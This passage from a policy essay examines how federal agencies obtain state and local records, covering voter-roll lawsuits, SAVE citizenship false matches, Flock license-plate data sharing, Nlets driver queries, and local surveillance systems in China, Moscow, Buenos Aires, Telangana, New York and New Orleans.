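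A Delaware judge dismissed another suit on the same ground on November 10. This reading still lets the department obtain the registration documents that voters submit, as Delaware Public Media reported in *Delaware federal judge dismisses DOJ case asking for electronic voter info* (2026). Those forms would have been a poor substitute for a finished list when clerks had to copy them by hand. Software that reads scanned forms could now rebuild part of the list, though the law requires officials to retain the documents for a period of less than two years. Pennsylvania's case is before the Third Circuit, where the state filed its brief in November (Santoni, *Pa. Election Chief Asks 3rd Circ. To Deny Feds Voter Info*, 2026).

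Common Cause, an advocacy group, and several voters challenged the campaign as a whole. On October 9 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan struck down the department's policy of collecting the rolls, checking them against citizenship databases and urging states to remove voters. She found that it violated Title III; the Privacy Act, which limits how federal agencies use personal records; and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make policy. CBS News' *Judge strikes down DOJ's policy of reviewing state voter rolls* reported that the ruling also covers rolls that states had already handed over. It therefore protects voters in states that had cooperated, which another state's refusal could not have done.

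The government appealed on October 16 and argued that its letters had only asked states to "please" provide information. Sooknanan replied that the letters had said the attorney general was "demanding" the lists, and on November 2 she refused to suspend her ruling during the appeal (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Common Cause v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2026)).

### SAVE and false matches

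The Justice Department wanted to run state voter rolls through Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a Homeland Security system for checking immigration status and citizenship. Congress created SAVE in 1986, and agencies used it mainly to check whether immigrants qualified for benefits. In 2025 the administration added Social Security data so SAVE could also verify the citizenship of many people born in the United States. The Agriculture Department has also run SNAP recipients' records through SAVE.

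Sooknanan ruled in June 2026 that the administration had built the expanded system unlawfully. The D.C. Circuit left that ruling in force on September 4, partly because the government had raised its main arguments about the Social Security Act only after losing (D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026)). Three weeks later the Supreme Court suspended the ruling while the appeal continues. Six justices supported the unsigned order, which did not decide whether the system is legal (Brittiney V (2026), in *The Court’s Stay Puts a Flawed Citizenship Machine Back*). State election officials can therefore use SAVE for now.

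SAVE has repeatedly flagged citizens as noncitizens because some of its data is out of date. Sneed (2026) reports in *Appeals court deals biggest setback yet to Trump DOJ's demands* that naturalized citizens face the greatest risk, since an old record may still list them as foreign. Sooknanan found in October that the Justice Department's policy had already removed citizens from state voter rolls.

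When a system searches for something rare, even a small error rate can make most of its results wrong. Suppose a state has 10 million registered voters, including 2,000 noncitizens, and a system flags every noncitizen but also wrongly flags one citizen in a thousand. About 10,000 of the roughly 12,000 people it flags would be citizens. These numbers are invented, but state reviews have consistently found that voting by noncitizens is extremely rare.

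Although California withheld its full voter roll, the Justice Department produced a list of 20,000 "likely" noncitizens whose ballots it wanted set aside in the November election. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles found that 42 percent of the names were not on the state's current roll and that the list included naturalized citizens (KJZZ, *The Supreme Court rejects a DOJ push to separate California ballots*, 2026). Lower courts refused to order the ballots set aside, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene on November 2. The Ninth Circuit later voted six to five to let the department resume asking officials in California and Washington State to set such ballots aside and warning them about prosecution (Bruch, in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Restores DOJ Authority to Seek Segregation*).

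Homeland Security used similar data to send armed officers to people's homes. The Justice Department supplied 50.6 million records from state rolls and, where states refused, from "unreliable commercial versions." Homeland Security had another 48.2 million from sources of "questionable provenance." It processed the data with "unknown artificial intelligence tools." Staff then had at most twelve minutes to decide whether to remove each person from the target list. These details come from an order by Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *High Likelihood Of Error* (2026).

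On October 21 the judge barred officers in nine states, until the polls closed, from targeting people they had reason to suspect were citizens or relying only on the matching data. A federal official had told her that staff reviewed records by hand and that the chance of misidentifying a citizen was low (KJZZ, *Federal judge restricts DHS field operations looking for noncitizen voters*, 2026). She answered that errors were likely even under the best conditions, because no federal database records the citizenship of all US residents (Boston 25 News, *Federal judge orders Trump administration to halt noncitizen voting investigation*).

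The search went ahead despite the states' refusal, but with worse data. Supporters of the federal demand can fairly say that an official roll would have removed the names of people who are not registered. But the roll would not have corrected federal records that still list naturalized citizens as foreign, and it would have made those citizens' current addresses easier to find.

### How much one refusal hides

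If a state refuses to hand over its records, the federal government can use commercial lists or its own files as a substitute. An illustrative calculation shows how much the government's own files can reduce the value of a refusal.

Suppose a state withholds a list of one million food assistance recipients, and an immigration agency wants their current addresses. Tax files have the current address for 70 percent of them, Social Security files for 50 percent and Medicaid files for 80 percent. Assume the agency can lawfully search and join all three, which current law often prevents. If the gaps in the files are independent, only 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 3 percent, of recipients have no current address in any of them.

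In practice, people missing from one file are more likely to be missing from the others, because they work for cash, move often or avoid government offices. Suppose 100,000 of the million live this way, and the three files have the right address for 25, 5 and 35 percent of them. For the other 900,000, the figures are 75, 55 and 85 percent, which keeps the overall averages the same.

| Federal files the agency can search | Unseen if gaps are unrelated | Unseen if gaps cluster |
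| --- | --- | --- |
| Tax | 30% | 30% |
| Tax and Social Security | 15% | 17% |
| Tax, Social Security and Medicaid | 3% | 6% |

If the agency can use all three files, the state's refusal hides the addresses of about 61,500 people. Three quarters of them have little paperwork, a group that makes up a tenth of the list. The refusal therefore gives little protection to most recipients but substantial protection to those the agency would otherwise struggle to find. Keeping the agency out of the Medicaid file raises the number to about 172,500, so a rule that separates federal files can make a state's refusal much more effective. The refusal also withholds facts that an address file lacks, such as who lives in the household and how much aid it receives.

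### Victories that rest on statutes

The states' main victories in the SNAP and voter-roll disputes rest on federal statutes, so judges could decide these cases without settling whether the anticommandeering rule covers information. Federal SNAP law restricts who may use applicants' records, Title III does not cover lists that states create, and the Privacy Act and Administrative Procedure Act constrain federal agencies. One of the few constitutional rulings came on November 2, when a federal judge in Washington, D.C. found the government's attempts to impose new ballot-counting procedures unconstitutional. That dispute was more about control over ballots than access to records.

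Congress can change the statutes behind these victories. It could rewrite SNAP law to allow immigration checks, or amend Title III to cover "any voter list a state maintains." Neither change would require a constitutional amendment, and a party that held the presidency and both chambers might pass either one if it could overcome a Senate filibuster.

The states would then have to rely on the Constitution, and their position would depend on the kind of record. For SNAP records, Congress could make data sharing a condition of federal money, and states could contest the terms. States would have less room to object over voter rolls, because the Constitution lets them set the rules for congressional elections but also lets Congress override those rules.

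## Local camera networks as a route to federal access

Many American police departments keep their license plate records in a shared online system that thousands of other agencies can search without sending the city a request. The city may therefore never get a chance to refuse, unlike the states, which could refuse when federal agencies asked for their food assistance and voter records. In 2025 and 2026, audits found that federal agents had searched camera records from cities that had forbidden such searches or did not know they were possible.

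### How a national search works

Automated license plate readers log each passing car's plate and use software to record what the car looks like. Flock Safety, founded in 2017, dominates the market. Police1's *When the camera becomes a tracker* puts Flock's network at about 120,000 cameras, used by more than 6,000 police agencies. Officers can search for a plate, or for a car with a particular roof rack or bumper sticker. They can also search for cars that often appear near each other, or get an alert when a car on a "hot list" passes a camera.

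According to the University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a police department can choose to keep its camera records to itself or let others search them. It can open them to named agencies, agencies within a certain distance, its whole state or the whole country. Ticking one box turns on the national search. A security expert quoted by ASIS International warned that broad sharing is the default on some platforms, and that consent on paper does not mean a department actually decided to share.

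Flock gives customers logs of who searched their cameras, when, for which plate and for what stated reason. The logs don't show what the search found, and officers type in the reason themselves, so a vague entry such as "investigation" can hide a search made for ICE. Reporters at 404 Media, a technology news site, discovered in May 2025 that local police were running searches for ICE, but only because some officers had entered "ICE" or "illegal immigration" as the reason.

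A national search covers thousands of networks at once, so even a village's cameras are included in a huge number of searches. In September 2026, the Wisconsin Institute for Law & Liberty sued Waukesha County and 11 municipalities over warrantless searches of the database. The plaintiffs allege that police in Elm Grove searched the village's six cameras about 250 times in three months, while outside agencies searched them about 3 million times. That would be roughly 33,000 outside searches a day, too many for any local police chief to review individually. Nearly all of them must have been broad searches that happened to include Elm Grove, so the total is a poor measure of interest in the village's drivers.

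### The Illinois and Washington audits

A 2023 Illinois law bars sharing license plate data to enforce immigration or abortion laws and requires police from other states to promise in writing not to use the data that way. In May 2025, reporters revealed that a Texas sheriff's office had searched more than 83,000 cameras in 6,809 networks for a woman who had taken abortion medication. The sheriff's office said it feared for her safety. IBTimes UK's *Police Could Use Nationwide License Plate Cameras to Track Women* reported that police records raised doubts about that explanation and questions about whether officers had considered charging her.

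The case led the Illinois Secretary of State, Alexi Giannoulias, to audit data sharing at a sample of 12 local police agencies. His office found that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, had been searching data from Illinois cameras through a pilot program. Flock's leaders did not know about the program, according to *Giannoulias' Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law*, a press release reprinted by Citizen Newspaper Group. Giannoulias ordered the company to end CBP's access, and Flock paused its federal pilots nationwide.

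Flock disputed that it had broken the law, though its chief executive conceded that the company had not created separate permissions for federal users. Adams (2025) pointed out in *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law* that the law contained no specific penalties, and found that just 14 Illinois departments had opened their records to 551 agencies outside the state. A sample of 12 agencies could show that CBP had access, but not how many Illinois departments were affected. According to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*, Giannoulias found weeks later that CBP also had access to plate data from the suburb of Forest Park, which used a Motorola system rather than Flock's.

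The University of Washington researchers filed public-records requests for search logs and sharing settings with 48 Washington agencies known to use Flock, and received records from 35. Although state law bars local police from spending resources on civil immigration enforcement, the Border Patrol appeared in the logs of 17 of the 22 agencies whose logs the researchers could tabulate. They distinguished three kinds of federal access.

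| Route | How it works | What the researchers found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Front door | A department shares its cameras directly with a federal agency | At least 8 agencies had opened their cameras to the Border Patrol |
| Back door | A federal agency searches cameras whose owner did not explicitly authorize it | The Border Patrol searched the cameras of at least 10 police departments this way |
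| Side door | An officer with access runs a search for a federal agent | A Yakima County sheriff's user ran two searches of 89 networks, giving the reason as "ICE" |

The Yakima County searches appeared in the logs of at least ten other agencies, so one cooperative officer had exposed drivers in all of those jurisdictions. Police elsewhere in the country ran thousands more searches of Washington cameras, giving reasons such as "immigration" or "criminal alien".

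In its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025), Flock complained of "many mischaracterizations and factual errors", and it has since denied that any agency has back-door access. The researchers could not tell whether the ten departments had turned on the national search without realizing that it gave federal users access. The answer affects who was at fault, but the Border Patrol could search the cameras either way. Some departments would not have noticed these searches. The city of Sedro-Woolley told the researchers it had no logs to release because it had never run the reports.

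Only three agencies, the Olympia police, the Mount Vernon police and the Kittitas County sheriff, showed no immigration-related searches. The researchers linked this to a policy of sharing only within Washington. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers' table lists out-of-state organizations with access to Kittitas County's cameras and covers only one month of the county's logs. Police in Lynnwood shared with no listed out-of-state agency, yet immigration searches were found there.

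### What cities found in 2026

Mountain View, California, had a written policy against sharing license plate data outside the state and required its police chief or a designee to approve each agency's access. In January 2026, the city announced that Flock had turned on the "nationwide" setting for its first camera in 2024 without the police department's knowledge. Over about three months, several federal agencies, including offices of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, searched that camera's data. Flock had kept no records from the period that could show whether those agencies obtained any data. The City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) adds that 29 of the city's 30 cameras had been open to California agencies the department had not approved.

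Flock accepted responsibility for similar failures elsewhere in the state. In *Flock Implements Enhanced Guardrails Across California* (2026), the company wrote that poor logging sometimes made it impossible to determine their cause. San Francisco police also found searches for federal and out-of-state agencies in an audit, according to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. A class action filed in February alleges that outside agencies searched the city's records more than 1.6 million times in seven months.

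Police in Savannah, Georgia, share license plate data with more than 1,700 agencies but not with ICE, yet an ICE agent still gained access. IBTimes UK's *ICE Agent Ran 983 Secret License Plate Searches on Mostly Hispanic Drivers* reports that the agent, who was married to a Savannah officer, used her login to run 983 searches between January and July 2026. He told investigators that every name he ran was an ICE target. An internal audit of the search logs found the unusual volume, but only after months of searches, and the department fired the officer.

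### Driver records and Nlets

A plate reader shows where a car has been. To learn the owner's name and address, an agent needs the state's driver records, which usually come through Nlets, a nonprofit network that state police agencies manage. In the year before October 2025, police agencies sent more than 290 million queries for driver data through Nlets. About 900,000 came from ICE, including its investigative branch, Homeland Security Investigations. These figures appear in a letter to governors from the Office of Senator Wyden (2025) and other Democrats in Congress.

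Each state decides which agencies can query its records and what they receive. The letter gives three reasons why state privacy laws often fail anyway. Many laws cover the motor vehicle department, but the state police operate the connection to Nlets. Many restrict what employees may do, but computers answer the queries without employee involvement. Others forbid sharing for immigration enforcement, but Nlets queries do not include their purpose. In each case the legislature has validly refused to help, but the system still shares records because nobody has changed how it works.

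Washington State shows how hard it is to restrict such a system by cutting off only some federal agencies. Its driver data carries a notice forbidding use for civil immigration enforcement. According to Axios' *Driver data used for immigration arrests, UW reveals* (2026), federal agents queried the data nearly 2.7 million times between January and November 2025. The state cut off ICE's deportation branch that November and Homeland Security Investigations in January 2026. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Research Update* (2026) confirmed that the deportation branch's queries stopped. However, CBP, which made most of the queries, kept its access.

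Nlets identifies each querying agency by a nine-character code, and Washington State blocks agencies by blocking their codes. When it blocked one CBP code on April 14, 2026, queries under a new code began the same day. Uno TV's *Tu licencia de conducir, la pista que usa ICE en Washington* reported that the university's researchers have found 38 federal codes used before arrests in the state. The researchers suspect that ICE borrows CBP's codes or asks CBP to run searches on its behalf.

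*Stopping the DMV-to-DHS Data Pipeline* (Marcos, 2026) describes stops in which agents drive to a place they consider promising, pick out a car, query its plate and check the owner's name against federal databases, all within minutes. FOX 13 Seattle's *ICE used loophole to access DOL driver data for over 350 arrests* reports that researchers had linked 356 immigration arrests in Washington to such queries by October 2026, up from nine in January. Some of that rise probably reflects better reporting, because the researchers count only arrests that people bring to their attention. Agents who had already chosen a car might also have stopped it without the query.

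Washington says it has stopped 108,170 attempts by immigration agencies to reach its driver data, though it cannot know how many of those agents then succeeded under another code. FOX 13 Seattle's *UW report says Washington driver data was used in 58 immigration arrests* reports that officials have declined to shut off Nlets entirely because police need it for criminal cases. Governor Bob Ferguson has also cited federal work against gun and human trafficking. *Maryland blocked sharing driver data sharing with ICE* (Zawodny, 2026) reports that a new Maryland law limits ICE's access to driver data, but agents still use the records to make traffic stops.

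### Fusion centres and purchased data

Fusion centres are offices where state, local and federal analysts share intelligence. States and cities own them and set them up with federal encouragement after the September 11, 2001 attacks. The Department of Homeland Security supports about 80 of them with grants and stations its own staff in many. An analyst with access to a local database can look up a car and pass the result to a federal colleague. The city's log records the fusion centre's search but not who received the result. In 2012 a Senate subcommittee found that much of the centres' intelligence reporting was poor and of little use against terrorism. Federal agencies may benefit more from the centres' access to local data than from their reports.

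Federal agencies can also buy data without any state's consent. In 2018 ICE began paying for access to a commercial license plate database that draws heavily on cameras mounted on repossession companies' vehicles. Those cameras keep recording even if a city removes all of its police cameras. Data brokers also sell addresses, phone records and driver's license numbers. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a customer's location history, but federal agencies have argued that the ruling does not apply when a company sells such data willingly.

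States supply some of this market's data themselves. Uno TV reported that Washington's licensing department had contracts with 14 data companies in 2025, including LexisNexis and Experian. The contracts forbid resale for civil immigration enforcement, but LexisNexis itself may be unable to see ICE's searches, so the state would struggle to detect a breach. The anticommandeering rule doesn't prevent this, because the federal government isn't ordering the state to do anything.

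The federal government can also demand state records in bulk from an intermediary that holds them. In 2026 the Transportation Department and Homeland Security sought identifying details of about 17 million commercial drivers from the nonprofit that runs a shared licensing index. A judge temporarily blocked the transfer of records from 21 states and Washington, D.C., according to Biometric Update's *Judge blocks Trump administration bid for driver identity database*.

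### Bans, deletion rules and cancelled contracts

By September 2026, 27 states had laws on plate readers, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras And Their Contracts Can (And Do) Have State-Specific Provisions*. Washington had no such law when the university published its 2025 study, but it is now one of four states that require routine records to be deleted within 21 days. Most other states with a limit allow 30 to 180 days, and some states set no limit.

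California bars its police from sharing license plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies. In October 2025 its attorney general sued the city of El Cajon for doing so. In 10News' *The legal battle between El Cajon and CA AG Rob Bonta*, the city's police department says that it reads the law differently and that the suit has nothing to do with immigration enforcement. The University of Washington researchers cite evidence that police regularly violate limits on sharing and use in California, Illinois and Virginia. Turning off the national search may also just lead agencies to share data directly with each other. *Public Policy vs. Private Sharing*, published by Have I Been Flocked, a site critical of Flock, describes a surge in such sharing after the company disabled the national search in California.

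Some cities have restricted access to their cameras or stopped using them on their own initiative. Ukiah, California, listed 318 agencies with access to its 14 cameras in September 2026 and three in November (Coryell, 2026, *Ukiah police cut off most agencies from license plate camera data*). To regain access, an agency must sign an agreement that forbids immigration searches and requires it to check its own searches at least every 60 days. An activist group counted more than 50 agencies or local governments that cancelled, suspended or rejected contracts or switched off cameras in roughly the first seven months of 2026 (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026, *Flock announces changes amid backlash over its license plate reader network*).

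Cancelling a camera service does not always end the recording. Police in Eugene, Oregon, ordered a camera shut down and later learned from a resident that Flock had reactivated it, according to a police oversight document from the City of Berkeley (2026).

Flock announced in August 2026 that it would cut its standard retention period from 30 days to seven, require a case code for each search, and let customers block outside searches by type of offence. Customers must adopt many of the changes by January 1. Critics answered that police would still decide whom to search for. The public may also learn less about those decisions. Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* quotes a January email in which the company said that customers' logs of outside searches would no longer include plates, typed reasons or officers' names. The researchers in Washington had relied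 on those reasons to identify immigration searches.

A warrant requirement would let judges, rather than police, decide whether camera records can be searched. In Oklahoma, federal judge Sara Hill ruled that a deputy violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, by retrieving about a month of records of a car's movements without a warrant. She excluded the resulting evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *Flock cameras and the Fourth Amendment*. Her decision does not bind other courts, and Flock says it conflicts with earlier rulings. Even if other courts follow her, excluding evidence would deter immigration agents less than police, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that the government can generally use illegally obtained evidence in deportation hearings.

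### Why police want to share

A police department that can search only its own cameras can't track a stolen car into the next city or a kidnapper into another state. Police credit the national network with finding missing people and tracking suspects in violent crimes. Mountain View's police, while apologizing for the unauthorized access, said the cameras had helped them investigate burglaries and a reported kidnapping. Researchers disagree about how much plate readers help reduce or solve crime overall, and some of the most favourable analysis comes from Flock.

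These uses do not all need the same access. To find a stolen car, a camera only has to compare each plate with a list and report a match, not store everyone else's movements. Reconstructing a murder suspect's route requires stored records, perhaps from several states, but investigators usually have time to send a request with a case number. Only an emergency such as a kidnapping calls for a fast search of past records in many places, and those searches are rare enough for someone to review each one afterward.

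### Designs that would make a refusal hold

The simplest change is to deny access by default. Washington State lists the Nlets codes it rejects, so a new code works until someone notices it. If the state instead listed the codes it accepts, a new code would return nothing until an official approved it. Under the same rule for cameras, neither the vendor nor a software update could open a city's records without the city's approval.

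Storing records locally would stop the vendor from including them in a national search. An outside officer would have to ask the city for them, and a city employee would see each request and could refuse it. Automation had removed that human decision, and an employee's refusal is the kind that *Printz* most clearly protects. Searches would take longer and require staff time, and a sympathetic employee could still run one as a favour.

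A city that prefers to use a vendor's servers could hold the encryption keys itself. Equipment under the city's control would read each plate and encrypt the record before uploading it, so the vendor would store data it could not read. A federal subpoena to the vendor would then produce nothing useful. This works only if searches also run on the city's equipment, because a vendor that has to decrypt the records to search them can still give others access to them.

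Deleting plate readings quickly protects even against a dishonest insider, because nobody can search a record that no longer exists. New Hampshire requires police to delete readings within three minutes unless they match a hot list of wanted vehicles, which preserves stolen-car alerts and almost eliminates location histories. A seven-day limit is much weaker, because an agent who searches every week can assemble a continuous record. Deletion also fails if another agency has already copied the data, or if federal agents can add plates to the hot list and follow cars as they move.

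A federal court could still order a city to produce any records it has kept. But investigators would have to name the ones they want and explain why, and the city could contest the order before handing anything over.

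## When states and cities build the surveillance themselves

A city that denies federal agents access to its camera records still has the cameras and the records. Many lower governments have chosen to build powerful surveillance systems, so they do not necessarily restrain surveillance.

Lower levels of government play three roles in surveillance. An agent builds systems on the central government's orders, as a Chinese county does when it carries out a national camera program. An independent builder acts for its own reasons, such as fighting crime, controlling unrest, gaining prestige or attracting technology companies. A supplier owns a system that the central government later uses, whatever its original purpose. These roles overlap, and an independent builder can become a supplier without adding cameras if the central government starts using its existing system.

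### China's prefectures

China's national government launches surveillance programs such as Skynet and Peaceful City, but local agencies buy and run much of the equipment. In August 2018, for example, a city police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a face-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people, close to the province's entire population.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether China's prefectures, the level of government below the provinces, buy face recognition in response to unrest and whether it then prevents further unrest. They used a database of news reports to count 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and matched these with police and security contracts signed between 2013 and 2019. Their main analysis leaves out contracts signed by the central and provincial governments, so it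 measures what prefectures chose to buy.

When unrest in a Chinese prefecture rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 incidents in a quarter, its security agencies signed roughly 0.7 more face-recognition contracts in the next quarter, an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations. The average was 1.7 contracts. This estimate controls for lasting differences between prefectures, national trends, and local income, population and revenue. A second estimate uses only the unrest that local weather helps to predict at times when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. Weather has no obvious connection to police budgets, so this method reduces the risk that a hidden local trend drives both unrest and spending. It gives a larger effect, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

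Measuring whether the technology works is harder, because prefectures that expect unrest buy more of it. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether weather that favoured unrest led to less of it in prefectures that had already bought more face recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in past purchases cut the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. The reduction was at least half where prefectures had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras without the software made no detectable difference.

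The evidence that face recognition suppresses unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest leads to purchases. The result is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level in two of the four versions of the main calculation. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other civilian agencies showed no clear calming effect, which suggests that policing matters, but the difference between the police and civilian estimates could be due to chance. News reports are also an imperfect measure of unrest, since police who identify protesters quickly may keep some protests out of the news.

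The study also found that police forces hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and that more of the new recruits went to desk jobs. In these prefectures, software seems to have replaced some of the patrol officers whose cooperation a ruler would otherwise need. The purchases also helped industry, as companies that won a security contract after a period of unrest became about three times as likely to start exporting.

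Chinese prefectures acted partly as agents of national programs and partly on their own initiative, since local unrest affected when they bought surveillance systems. But the study covers the 2010s, before police could use today's language models to search and summarize records.

AI policy shows a similar division of labour. Wu argued in *Techno-Federalism* (2025) that Chinese local governments are pivotal in carrying out AI policy and experimenting with it, although authority remains more centralized than in the United States. Wu draws on the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann, who found that local officials may develop their own policy models while top leaders decide which ones spread. In February 2025, for example, Shenzhen's Futian district introduced 70 "digital employees" built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Later that year, national rules on public-security video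 systems and face recognition took effect. Because a Chinese district has no protected right to keep a policy that the central government dislikes, its experiments mostly give the central government tested ideas to copy.

### Moscow

Moscow built its camera network quickly. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the mayor's website reported just over 3,500 cameras in May 2017. By September 2020 the city had about 175,000, all with live face recognition, which checks people against a watchlist as they pass. By 2022 it had more than 220,000.

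The city also supplied data to federal agencies from early on. A federal decree of April 2017 required underground stations in the highest security class to have cameras that could identify wanted people, and to store the data for at least 30 days. It also gave two federal bodies access to the data: the police and the Federal Security Service, Russia's domestic intelligence agency. The mayor was an ally of President Vladimir Putin, so the city had little reason to resist federal use of its cameras.

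In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found photographs of him on Telegram, identified him in less than two days, and arrested him at an underground station a week after the protest. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about 283 euros, for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration.

Glukhin said the police had told him that face-recognition cameras helped them find him, but he could not prove it, because Russian law did not require police to record their use of the technology. The European Court accepted his account, partly because the government offered no other explanation for how police identified him so fast. In July 2023 the court ruled unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. It criticized Russian law for not limiting which offences could justify face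 recognition or which people police could target.

In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights required detailed rules and strong safeguards for face recognition, especially for live use, but did not reject it altogether, as Cocito (2024) explains. Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, so the judgment came too late to have much practical effect there.

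Moscow had promoted its cameras as protection against crime, but the authorities also came to use them to find soldiers for Russia's war in Ukraine. After Putin ordered a partial mobilization in September 2022, activists reported that police were using face recognition in the metro to find men who had been called up. In April 2023 the city's military commissar said publicly that its video surveillance would help to locate conscripts.

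### Buenos Aires and Telangana

In Buenos Aires, the national government supplied records to the city. In April 2019 the city began comparing faces on its cameras with a national list of roughly 40,000 wanted people, using photographs from the national identity registry. The list contained Guillermo Ibarrola's identity number instead of that of another man with the same name, an error that even perfect face matching would not have prevented. Police soon detained Ibarrola for six days because of the error.

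A digital rights group sued, and in April 2022 a city judge suspended the system after evidence emerged that the city had requested registry data on about seven million people, including leading politicians. In September, another city judge ruled that the way the city had run the system was unconstitutional, partly because the required oversight bodies were not working. An appeals court upheld that decision in 2023, and the city could restart the system only after putting safeguards in place.

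Local courts stopped a local abuse, but only after three years. The national registry could have stopped the abuse sooner if it had released photographs only of people on the wanted list. The usual argument for noncooperation also applies when a central government holds the records, because it can restrain a city by refusing to share them.

India's constitution gives policing to the states. Parties other than Prime Minister Narendra Modi's have governed the southern state of Telangana since its creation in 2014, but this political independence from the centre did not make the state cautious about surveillance. It was an early adopter of face recognition, and in 2018 its police added the technology to a mobile app so that officers could photograph someone on the street and search for a match.

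In May 2021 police in Hyderabad, the state capital, stopped the activist S.Q. Masood and photographed him after he refused to remove his pandemic mask. He asked the state's High Court to end the use of face recognition, arguing that no law authorized it and that it violated the constitutional right to privacy. In January 2022 the court ordered the state to respond but did not halt the system. The national crime records bureau had already invited bids in 2019 for a face-recognition system that police throughout India could use. Such a system is much easier to build when state police already collect and label photographs.

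### New York

New York City limits its help to immigration officers, yet its police department runs one of the country's most extensive surveillance systems. In 2012, the department and Microsoft unveiled the Domain Awareness System, which combined video from about 3,000 cameras with license plate readings, emergency calls and police records. Federal security grants helped pay for the early work, and the city negotiated 30 percent of Microsoft's revenue from selling the system to others.

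Aronczyk (2026) reported in *A look at how the NYPD built its surveillance system* that New York City adopted and paid for its police surveillance without the public oversight that cities usually require. In 2020 the city council passed the POST Act, which requires the police department to publish a policy for each surveillance tool. The department revealed little in its first policies. It wrote that federal agencies could get "limited access" to its computer systems case by case but didn't name the agencies that had it, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys*.

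The department has used face recognition since 2011. A former commander of its Real Time Crime Center defends the practice in Police1's *Your agency has the technology. Can you explain how it's being used?* He says that a match is only a lead, and that detectives must check, for example, whether the person was in jail or out of the country at the time of the crime.

The city's police watchdog found in November 2026 that those safeguards were uneven. The department's main face-recognition unit ran about 26,000 analyses in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*. In its intelligence division, about a third of the searches recorded in 2024 and 2025 were marked as not reviewed by a supervisor.

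Police also sent 98 approved requests to Customs and Border Protection (CBP) between October 2023 and October 2025, asking it to search images outside the department's own collections. The logs showed no refusals and little explanation for the approvals. The watchdog did not identify which federal databases were involved. The requests are a tiny fraction of the department's searches, but they show how a city can refuse immigration officers access to its jails while its police routinely work with CBP.

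In another case, involving a pro-Palestinian demonstrator, a police investigator had a fire department official search Clearview AI, a commercial face database. A judge found the search broke police policy. The city council has since required records of any edits to photographs and yearly audits of face recognition. The police had rejected similar recommendations in 2022, so local oversight took several years to produce stronger rules. The police department says it does not use live face recognition.

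### New Orleans

New Orleans banned police use of face recognition in 2020, then loosened the ban in 2022 to allow searches in certain violent-crime cases. The revised ordinance still forbade using the technology as a "surveillance tool". Around the same time, a nonprofit called Project NOLA began running live face recognition for the police.

Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded Project NOLA in 2009. It collects video from more than 5,000 cameras, mostly on private property whose owners pay a yearly fee. According to NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), about 200 of those cameras can recognize faces, and the system looks for roughly 250 people on its "hot lists". Some are wanted by government agencies, and Lagarde adds others he believes are involved in serious crime.

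For about two years, New Orleans police officers received alerts on an app when a camera spotted someone on a list. Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025, shortly before The Washington Post revealed the arrangement. The city council then considered an ordinance that would have allowed live face recognition but banned the use of its data for immigration enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation’s first real-time facial recognition policing program*. The council delayed a vote in September and never passed the measure.

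The pause was incomplete. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) describes emails in which officers were still sending Lagarde photographs in November 2025 so that his system could find suspects. The department dismissed complaints about this, saying that sending the photographs did not count as "use" of face recognition. In December Project NOLA reopened its network to police, but the live alerts remained suspended. Stanley, who works for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), thinks it is reasonable to presume that police were still using the system in April 2026, though the emails he cites end in November.

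Kirkpatrick would prefer a city-owned system because she thinks a private company cannot settle the public's privacy concerns. An ACLU official in Louisiana told NPR that this idea stalled over fears that the state or federal government would take over such a system. Lagarde defends private ownership, saying the community keeps control because each host can unplug a camera.

But people who walk past a camera have no such choice, and Project NOLA still runs searches for federal agencies despite being privately owned. It is also more legally exposed to federal demands than the city is, because the anticommandeering rule does not protect private organizations. Because Project NOLA is not a government body, public-records laws do not generally cover its files. The public learned of the continued searches from police emails.

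### Many small systems or one large one

Defenders of local surveillance can reply that many small systems are less dangerous than one large one. A mayor who misuses a city's cameras cannot track a national opposition party, and residents can confront the people responsible. *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (Morales and Gutierrez, 2026) describes a five-hour public hearing on February 5, 2026, at which police admitted they were still using face recognition without any internal procedures. The police chief banned it the next day. Opposition in one city would probably not have made a national agency change course so quickly.

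Dedyaev found that most of the city AI systems in a small sample serve residents rather than police them, which also supports the local side. But Dedyaev notes that local governments often have limited capacity and rely on informal, inconsistent oversight. Milwaukee's commissioners learned of the continuing searches only because one of them asked. In New Orleans, the council had written a rule but had no reliable way of knowing whether police followed it.

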